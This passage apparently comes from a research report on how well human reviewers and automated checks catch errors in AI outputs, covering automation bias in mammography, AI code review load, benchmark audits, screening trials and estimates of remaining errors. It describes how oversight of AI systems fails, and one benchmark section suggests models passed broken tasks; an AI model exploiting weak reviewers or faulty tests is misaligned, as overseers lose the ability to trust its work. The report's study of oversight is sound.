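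| Cut-off | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Errors caught, of 200 | False alarms, of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 168 | about 1,550 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 100 | about 220 |

Raising the cut-off is reasonable if false alarms are expensive, but it can be a bad trade when a missed error could kill someone.

The true shift may be smaller than the average in these studies. Shifts were larger in small studies than in big ones, which can happen when journals prefer striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The shift was also larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right, which many reviewers at work never find out. Nearly all of these studies used pictures, so we don't know how large the effect is for someone reading contracts or code.

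If it does carry over, reviewers will miss a larger share of a model's errors as the model improves. Removing some of the error-free cases before review may not help much. In comments reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe pointed out that if software removed half of all mammograms from the queue, the share with cancer would rise only from about 0.4% to 0.8%.

Whether a reviewer catches an error depends on how common that kind of error is, as well as how common errors are overall. In an airport-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who reliably catches a model's common mistakes may therefore still miss rare ones.

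### Wrong suggestions from a machine

Reviewers often see a model's answer before they have formed their own, and may accept it even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

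| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table has no figures for unaided reading, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping the readers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also cautions against applying the figures to practice, because the system was simulated.

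AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study in which ten readers assessed cases alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system's marks on the images. The final analysis covered 60 cases. For the 14 cancers that the system had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when they used the system. They seem to have taken the lack of a mark as a sign that nothing was wrong. But the share of wrongly marked healthy cases that they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Practice could explain some of that improvement, since all the readers worked unaided first.

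Experience protected readers more in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" in 63% of readings without AI and 23% with it, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Experience still can't be relied on as a defence, because each figure comes from only 30 readings and the very experienced radiologists in the 2023 study did much worse after wrong suggestions.

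Machine assistance can still do more good than harm. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes a 2025 study in which AI support improved radiologists' accuracy. Suppose readers working alone find 70% of cancers, and with a machine's help find 90% of those it marks and 40% of those it misses. They will then find more cancers with the machine if it marks more than 60% of them, but they will be less likely to find the ones it misses than if they were working alone.

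### Disagreement, fatigue and errors after quality control

Reviewers also disagree with one another. In the July 2026 study, six of the ten readers working alone marked a suspicious area on one normal mammogram. When two reviewers disagree about whether an output is right, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 20% of outputs, their average error rate is therefore at least 10%.

High agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. Two reviewers who each flag 5% of outputs at random will agree on 90.5% of them, mostly because neither flags anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

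$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If the two reviewers agree on 94% of outputs, kappa is only 0.37, and each reviewer flags two in five of the outputs the other flags.

A second reviewer who checks the first one's work doesn't catch everything either. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, had experts record how data sets described in 100 conference papers were made and checked. A second expert then corrected each record. When the researchers re-annotated 100 data points from these records, 26% were still wrong. Many of the errors confused labels written by people with labels produced by a model.

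That 26% is a doubtful estimate of the overall error rate. The researchers don't explain in the paper's main text how they chose the 100 data points, and they used the outputs of a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, in the re-annotation. If they picked points where the model disagreed with the experts, the sample would contain unusually many errors. The model's answers may also have influenced the people re-annotating the data. Still, 26 errors got past a second expert's check, which shows that such a check can miss many errors.

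Reviewers' attention also limits what they catch. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for rare or common targets and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code, links heavy workloads to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

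### Review load when AI writes the code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how code review changed at a software company that set out to double its programmers' output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

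| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but gave about twice as many approvals without comment.

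The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes didn't rise. Perhaps the lost reviews had caught few serious defects, or the AI tools caught them instead. But this measure includes only problems that someone noticed and chose to undo. He and colleagues see the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. They also studied only one company, which had unusually generous budgets for AI tools.

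AI-written code may take longer to review. At one company, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from the first human review to acceptance, although they went through about the same number of review rounds. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for code written by people.

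### Whether explanations help reviewers

In the experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), people who could see a model's internal workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them. The 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model's predictions, and the researchers varied how many features the model used and whether its workings were visible. Participants who saw a model with few features and visible workings were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely.

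This limits the argument for readable models. An expert with time to study a four-rule list can find a flaw in it, but a reviewer who sees the same rules beside every case may pay less attention to the case itself. The participants weren't professional valuers, though, and a specialist might use the information better.

According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, however, less experienced readers in a 2026 mammography study benefited more from heat maps than the others did. Six radiologists read 200 examinations alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus heat maps. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. This is weak evidence because the study had only six readers in three experience groups.

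An explanation of a model's output is most likely to help a reviewer when checking it takes less work than redoing the task. For example, a reviewer can quickly confirm a figure in a summary if the model gives the page it came from. A list of feature weights rarely allows such a check, because the reviewer doesn't know what the right weights would be.

### Designing the review

Reviewers can judge a case before they see the model's answer. AuntMinnieEurope reports a proposal that radiologists first read each image unaided and record their impression. The support for this is indirect. In one study, readers found far more of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked alone, but the study didn't test whether they would have kept their own judgement after seeing the AI's. The method also takes more time. When the output is a long text, a reviewer can instead list what a good answer must contain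 before reading the model's.

Two people can read the same output independently. If each misses 30% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 9% of errors will get past both. If either can flag an output and each has a false alarm rate of 5%, the combined false alarm rate is nearly 10%.

Reviewers' misses are only partly independent. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, cite a study in which missing a letter once hardly changed a person's chance of missing it again in the same display. But in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people missed the same type of target twice in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected if misses were independent. Two reviewers may also miss the same error because they share a blind spot or both expect errors to be rare.

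*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that direct tests of paired searching have had conflicting results. In the experiment that found no benefit, the two searchers worked together, so it wasn't a good test of independent reading.

Planting known errors among real outputs has better experimental support. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with a known T and showing the students afterwards where it was raised the detection rate on the real displays without a significant rise in false alarms. In a harder version with two kinds of target, the detection rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common. Airports do something similar by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage.

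When people searched for two kinds of target but the researchers planted only one, detection of the other kind didn't improve. An organisation should therefore plant many kinds of error, including ones that its reviewers rarely meet, and keep a list so that it can remove them before anyone uses the outputs. It should also watch the false alarm rate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that this rate rose in an earlier experiment that used bursts of frequent targets.

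A workload limit is easy to calculate but hard to enforce. If a careful review takes five minutes, one person can do at most 96 in eight hours. A reviewer given 300 outputs in that time has only 96 seconds for each. He et al. recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review. The evidence for a limit comes from observing overloaded reviewers, and doesn't establish how many cases a day are too many.

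### Legal duties of oversight

Many laws address the risk of wrong outputs by requiring a person to oversee the system. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people can't reliably provide the required oversight. A legal duty of oversight can then make a faulty system look acceptable and shift the blame for its errors from the officials who chose it to the staff who operate it. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works.

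One reply is that the experiments show how people perform in badly designed reviews. Readers working alone found most of the cancers that the commercial system had missed. A law could require better conditions for reviewers instead of giving up on them. This counters the claim that oversight can't work, but it doesn't meet Green's demand for evidence that it does. Since the same reviewers can do well or badly depending on how they are shown the machine's answer, Green seems right to put the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the system.

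Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, though awareness alone may not protect them from it. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

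These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 14 doesn't set a minimum detection rate for human overseers.

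## Human review and automated checks on the same cases

To compare human reviewers and automated checks fairly, researchers need to give both the same outputs, score their verdicts against correct answers established independently of both, and count missed errors as well as false alarms. Separate studies can't show which is better at checking, because they use different outputs with different errors.

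Comparisons of human review and automated checks often lack an independent standard, which can greatly change the result. Suppose 100 outputs contain 20 errors. People find 12 and a program finds 12, but only six of the errors are found by both. Each has detected 60% of the errors. But if the researchers treat the people's verdicts as the truth, the people score 100%, the program scores 50%, and the program's other six correct flags count as false alarms.

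### Code changes that passed the tests

In March 2026, METR compared maintainers' judgements with the tests of SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that OpenAI had audited a month earlier. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and decided whether they would accept each one. METR didn't tell them who had written the changes. For its main comparison, METR used the changes that passed the tests and assumed that maintainers would have rejected all the others.

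The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the pass rate on the tests, compared with 34.9 points without the scaling.

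The 68% means that maintainers rejected about 15 changes their own projects had once accepted. Standards may have risen since then, and the maintainers couldn't run the usual automated tests during the review. Their decisions also depend partly on taste. The maintainers rated about 85% of the merged changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over finishing touches. A single rejection is therefore weak evidence that a change is bad.

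The correction for this noise is uncertain because it is based on only 47 changes. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and at those extremes the model's 50% would become 62% or 42%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The correction also assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI-written code as often as they reject good human code.

The gap was 18 points for one project, 23 for another and 43 for pytest, a tool for testing software. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so we can't tell whether that project had weaker tests or a stricter reviewer.

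The maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and the tests had missed these failures. They rejected others that worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to detect. The average gap of 24 points combines both kinds of rejection, so it doesn't measure how often the tests miss broken code. The mix also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more changes than its predecessor that passed the tests but failed functionally, while the later improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

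The agents had one attempt at each task, whereas a human programmer could revise a change after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim the models were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

The study also gives little information about the tests' false alarms. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes, across 27 tasks, that had failed the tests, and found one task where a valid change had failed. That is a far smaller share than in OpenAI's audit, but neither set of tasks was a random sample.

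### Faulty tasks in a benchmark

OpenAI came closer to a direct comparison in July 2026, when it had both people and AI agents look for faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents, which could run the tests and read the surrounding code, then examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each of the same tasks.

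| | Agents with a researcher's final judgement | Panels of five engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks marked as broken | 200 (27.4% of the benchmark) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tasks where low test coverage was the main fault | 4.1% of the benchmark | 9.4% |

A test has low coverage if an incomplete solution can pass it. The agents may have found fewer cases of low coverage because it leaves less evidence. An overly strict test leaves a record of sound solutions that failed it, but a reviewer notices low coverage only by working out what the test should have checked.

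The engineers' higher count doesn't prove that they were more accurate, because no independent standard shows whether the extra 49 tasks were broken or the engineers were too critical. OpenAI interprets the difference as caution by the agents. It also reports that "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any task the agents flagged, which suggests that the agents raised few false alarms by the engineers' standard.

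The two sets of verdicts weren't fully independent. The engineers first judged the cases on their own, but they could then see the pipeline's analysis before choosing a label. A researcher made the final decision on the agents' side, so the comparison is between two ways of combining people and machines.

Neither side examined the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so the study can't be used to estimate how many faults both missed. If the filter missed many faulty tasks, OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the benchmark is broken will be too low. The best models' score had reached 80.3%, which suggests that some broken tasks can be passed, because a model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would have scored between 66% and 73%, depending on whose count of broken tasks is right.

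### What people and AI tools notice in code

People and tools may also look for different things. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) collected 234 problems that human reviewers had raised in 184 proposed code changes, and wrote a test for each problem. They asked four AI tools to review the same changes. A coding agent revised the code using each tool's comments, and the tool got credit if the revised code passed the test.

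The four tools each scored between 20.1% and 32.1%, and together they covered 41.5% of the problems. The human score is 100% only because the human comments serve as the ground truth. A tool that found a serious bug the reviewers had missed would get no credit for it.

A tool can also fail a test even though it found the problem. In one change, a database field could hold only 200 characters. A human reviewer wanted a field type without that limit. Claude Code noticed the same problem but suggested raising the limit, and it failed because the test checked for the reviewer's field type. Of the 234 tests, 192 inspect the text of the code in this way. On the 42 that run the code, three tools each scored 38.1% and the fourth scored 31.0%.

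To check whether the tools' other comments were useful, two of the researchers read 92 comments on six of the changes and judged 84% of them useful. The sample is small, but it suggests that the low scores probably didn't come mainly from poor comments. The tools commented more often than people on unhandled corner cases and testing, and less often on design, documentation and maintainability. They scored only 7.9% to 27.0% on the maintainability problems that people raised.

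Finding many such problems takes knowledge of the project. One reviewer asked a programmer to detect the Google Colab environment the same way the rest of the code did. The submitted version wasn't obviously wrong, and a tool that checked only the change would probably not have flagged it.

In its 2024 CriticGPT study, OpenAI compared people and a model on code review. It trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code, partly on bugs that contractors had planted. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. These models are long out of date, but the study is an early example of a model finding more errors while people remove some of its false alarms.

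People can also guide where an automated check searches. *Following Dragons* (Luu, Pasdar and colleagues, 2026) used old review comments to guide a fuzzer, a program that runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs and records crashes. The software was PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Reviewers had once debated how to stop a PHP feature from running out of memory. A researcher marked the variable that sets the memory size, and the fuzzer then favoured inputs that gave this variable new values, one of which crashed PHP.

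With marks placed where reviewers had raised concerns, the fuzzer found 31 distinct crashes across 34 versions of PHP, with 24 hours for each version. Without the marks it found 7, of which 6 were among the 31. A crash is a good standard of truth because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But Luu and colleagues didn't report a comparison with marks placed elsewhere, so some of the gain may come from the marks themselves rather than from the reviewers' insight.

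### One reader and one machine on the same mammograms

Breast screening has the best evidence, because later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers that radiologists and other trained readers missed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared a Google system with the original first reader on mammograms from 115,973 women in the UK, and counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months.

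The AI system detected 54.1% of these cancers and the human readers 43.7%. Both figures look low because many of the cancers appeared only years later. The false alarm rate was 5.7% for the system and 4.8% for the readers. For every 1,000 women, the system would have found about two more cancers and raised about nine more false alarms.

This study meets all the conditions for a fair comparison reasonably well, but its method of determining who had cancer slightly favours the human readers, because only women they recalled in the original screening had further tests. A cancer that only the AI system would have flagged counts in the system's favour only if it was found within 39 months. On the other hand, Google built the system, and Google researchers took part in the study.

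The result also depends on the system's threshold. When the researchers ran the system silently at two screening services in 2023 and 2024, it initially flagged 11% to 12% of women, while the first human reader flagged 4% to 5%. Equipment and readers' habits had changed since 2016, the year used to set the threshold, and the researchers had to raise the threshold.

### When people rule on a machine's flags

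Two people normally read each mammogram in the UK. An arbitration panel decides if they disagree or, at some centres, whenever either wants to recall the woman. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested replacing the second reader with the same Google system. They used past mammograms from 45,602 women, and 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases that needed it.

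The table gives the share of cancers flagged before and after arbitration. Before arbitration, a flag from either reader counts.

| | Two people, before | Two people, after | Person and AI, before | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Cancers diagnosed before the next screening | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
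| False alarm rate | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

Before arbitration, the pair that included the AI system flagged more than twice as many of the later cancers. Arbitration removed most of that advantage. The arbitrators dismissed roughly 3,900 of this pair's false alarms, but also about 117 cancers, 93 of which the system had flagged.

The arbitrators sometimes had good reason to distrust the system. The researchers knew the location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the system had failed to mark it correctly, so it may have reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. In another 24 cases, the system had marked the cancer and nothing else, yet the arbitrators overruled it.

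After arbitration, the two workflows found similar numbers of cancers, 7.8 per 1,000 women with AI and 7.6 without. Kelly and colleagues had estimated that replacing the second reader with AI would raise detection by about 18%, but they calculated this before arbitration, so it measures what the AI could flag rather than what people would act on. The main benefit in Warren and colleagues' study was an estimated 40% reduction in reading time.

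### A randomised screening trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a different arrangement in real screening. An AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The system also highlighted suspicious findings for the radiologists. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

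*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening was due. The rates of cancers found at screening come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that AI support reduced reading work by 44%.

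| | With AI support | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The two groups contained different women, but random assignment made them comparable. The trial measured both missed cancers and false alarms, and AI support did at least as well on each. The evidence for fewer interval cancers is weaker than the 12% drop suggests, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to rule out a rise of more than 20%, and it did so only narrowly. The phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is therefore stronger than this result can support.

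The detection rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It rose significantly, but mainly because radiologists with AI support found more cancers at screening. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the rate would still have risen to about 78%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The European panel thinks most of the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

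MASAI had no AI-only group, so it can't show how much the radiologists contributed. It does show that combining AI with radiologists can save work without losing accuracy, despite the risk of automation bias.

### Combinations against the better of the two

Across many tasks, a person and a machine working together often do worse than the machine alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results.

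| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |

Two of the three tasks in one experiment suggest why it matters whether people or the AI system do better alone. The AI system was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the combination 69%, which was worse than the AI system alone. On identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI system. In more than 95% of the combinations the researchers studied, a person made the final decision.

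The average loss of 0.23 may be somewhat too large, because picking the better of two measured scores makes the baseline too high. The best of several cross-validation scores is too optimistic for the same reason. This bias can't explain the gain where people were better alone, since it makes a gain harder to find. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the analysis found no overall effect in just the studies from 2022 and 2023.

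Newer evidence still suggests a loss on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because it uses only the 171 of 1,955 comparisons from experiments that also tested AI alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this may reflect other differences between the experiments.

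The newer analysis also used automated checking with limited human review. AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from a different family checked more papers. The researchers acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors.

People may do better once they learn when a machine is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the papers from the 2024 study. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better when people got feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people got this feedback, but with losses when they didn't. These findings are tentative because few of the experiments were designed to test the effect of feedback. They would fit the screening results,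 though, since the arbitrators in the British study couldn't learn which of the system's early warnings had been correct.

Most of these experiments involved people making decisions with advice, and many used a single score that doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms, so they are only indirect evidence about checking outputs.

### Results by type of error

The comparisons don't favour people or machines overall, but they do show differences between types of error.

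| Type of error | Who is more likely to catch it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes and failures of conditions that a program can test | Automated checks | They miss whatever the tests don't cover |
| Unhandled corner cases in code | AI reviewers seem to raise more of them | Some of their comments are false alarms |
| Requirements that the existing tests leave out | People | Without an independent standard, some of their extra findings may be wrong |
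| Poor design and departures from a project's conventions | People | They often disagree, even about work that their project once accepted |
| Early signs of cancer on a mammogram | The AI system | It raises more false alarms and sometimes marks the wrong place |
| False alarms from a machine | People | They also dismiss some of its correct warnings |

The evidence is strongest for mammograms, because years of follow-up provided a standard that depended only partly on the readers. It is weakest for design and conventions, where the only standard is other reviewers' opinion, which can be unstable, as the maintainers' 68% shows.

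## Dividing the checking and estimating the errors that remain

People and automated checks tend to catch different errors, so many organisations will want both. They then have to decide which outputs people should read, and estimate how many errors remain.

### Choosing what people read

Suppose again that a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. Reviewers have time to read 650 outputs, and they catch 75% of the errors they read. A random 650 would contain 13 errors on average, and the reviewers would catch about 10. If they instead read the 650 outputs that the automated check flagged in the earlier example, 160 of which are wrong, they would catch 120 errors. Of the 80 errors that remain, 40 would be in outputs the reviewers read and passed, and 40 in outputs the check didn't flag.

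Choosing what to read in this way is called triage, and it works only as well as the signal used to choose. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) measured triage on answers to financial questions, assuming there was time to review 20% of them. Signals from the models' outputs caught only 7% to 25% of the models' confident wrong answers, while random selection would catch about 20%. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations caught 26% to 40%, but a buyer who uses a model through a developer's service usually can't see its activations.

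### How much reading triage saves

Three studies from 2026 estimate the saving. None of them observed reviewers at work, so each had to assume how well people would do.

In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) studied two data sets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. Two experts found that 42.5% of 275 FOLIO formulas and 42% of 100 MALLS formulas were wrong. A language model then classified each formula and rewrote those it marked wrong or ambiguous. If reviewers first read the formulas with uncertain classifications, then those marked wrong, and finally those approved, they would reach 90% accuracy after reading about 20% of FOLIO or 5% of MALLS. If they read the original formulas in random order, they would have to read 76% to reach the same accuracy.

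The order of reading can't explain all of this. Raising FOLIO from 57.5% to 90% correct means fixing at least 32.5% of the formulas, so without the model's rewrites people would have to read at least that many, even in a perfect order. The rewrites must have fixed the rest, and they accounted for most of the gain on MALLS. The errors and the model's verdicts are measured, but the reviewer is simulated and corrects every error it reads. Real reviewers would do worse, since the two experts at first disagreed about whether 9.1% of the FOLIO formulas were correct.

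In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested models on the kind of document work financial firms do, such as extracting a fund's terms. Ahuja aimed to leave at most 1% of the output elements wrong, and used half the cases to set a confidence threshold, then applied it to the other half.

| Tool | Share people must read | Set-ups that stayed within 1% |
|---|---|---|
| States no confidence | 100% | 20 of 20 |
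| Cites sources and states its confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| Also checks its own output | 44% | 16 of 20 |

The models' outputs are measured, though mostly on artificial documents that are cleaner than real ones. The 100% comes from Ahuja's assumption that a reviewer without confidence scores has to read everything. But the plain tool got only 3.8% of elements wrong overall, so reading a random three quarters of its output would bring the average error rate below 1%. Ahuja also assumed that reviewers catch every error they read. The tool that stated its confidence got 5.2% of elements wrong, so if reviewers caught only 75% of those errors, 1.3% of elements would still be wrong even after reviewers had read everything, and no threshold could meet the target.

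In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated checks on US food-assistance payments. Under a new law, states will have to pay if their payment error rate is 6% or more. Reviewers can work through cases that a statistical model rates as risky, or check specific discrepancies that a language model flags in the case files. In the simulation, getting below 6% in the typical state cost about seven times as much with risk scores alone as with both methods.

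The study uses real records of past errors but assumes how well the AI flags perform. Chohlas-Wood supposed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the files, and that 80% of its flags would be right. Checking a flag would take 5 minutes and, if the flag was right, lead to a correction 80% of the time. Searching one part of a case without a flag would take 10 minutes and, if that part contained an error, lead to a correction half the time. On these figures, correcting an error takes about 8 minutes with flags. Without them, it takes 20 minutes if every part searched contains an error, and longer otherwise. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the assumptions. When Chohlas-Wood varied them one at a time, the ratio ranged from 2.5 to 14.

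The simulation is a better reason to combine methods than the factor of seven. Flags alone brought only 19 of 27 jurisdictions below 6%, because the AI can't flag income that an applicant never reported. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised the number to 26.

### What a clean sample can rule out

In the example with 10,000 outputs, we assumed that the check missed 40 errors. In practice, people have to estimate this number by reading a sample of the 9,350 unflagged outputs. Suppose they read 100 at random and find no errors.

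If a share p of the outputs is wrong, a random sample of n contains no errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When a sample contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5%, which is close to 3/n. For a sample of 100 outputs, the limit is about 3%, so as many as 280 errors could remain among the 9,350, which is more than the model made in total.

| Unflagged outputs read, none wrong | 95% upper limit | Errors that could remain | Chance of a clean sample if 40 are wrong |
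|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 280 | 65% |
| 300 | 1% | 94 | 27% |
| 700 | 0.43% | 40 | 4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 | practically none |

Ruling out rare errors takes a lot of reading, because people must read ten times as many outputs to cut the limit to a tenth. A larger sample is also more likely to contain an error, which raises the limit. If people read 700 outputs and found three errors, their best estimate would be 40 errors among the 9,350, but the upper limit would be about 100.

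These limits assume that the people reading the sample notice every error. If they catch only 75%, finding none in a sample of 100 still allows an error rate of up to about 4%, or nearly 370 errors. An audit sample therefore needs slower and more careful reading than everyday review involves.

### Estimating from overlap

Comparing two separate searches of the same outputs is another way to estimate how many errors remain. Suppose people find 60 errors, an automated check finds 80, and 48 are common to both. The people found 60% of the check's errors (48 of 80). If they also found 60% of all errors, there are 100 in total. The two searches together found 92 different errors, so an estimated 8 remain.

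Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, derived this estimate for two proofreaders. If they find A and B misprints, with C in common, the estimated total is

$$\hat M=\frac{A\,B}{C}$$

The estimate requires independence, meaning that one reader's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other found it. Suppose there are 40 more errors that neither the people nor the check can detect, such as a wrong figure in the source document that both rely on. A, B and C stay the same, so the estimate is still 100, but the true total is 140 and 48 errors remain instead of 8.

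The formula also underestimates the total when some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 50 easy errors and 50 hard ones, and two searches each independently find 90% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones. Each search finds 50 errors, with 41 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 61. The searches have found 59 different errors, so 41 remain, but the formula implies that only about 2 do. Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, warned that conclusions from proofreading models can be extremely misleading when some misprints are harder to detect than others.

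In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) tested such estimates on documents with known defects, which software professionals at NASA had inspected. The estimates tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors, when no version of the method was accurate enough. For four or more, the researchers recommend a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. An organisation with one reviewer and one automated check has the equivalent of only two inspectors, so it should treat its overlap estimate as a likely minimum.

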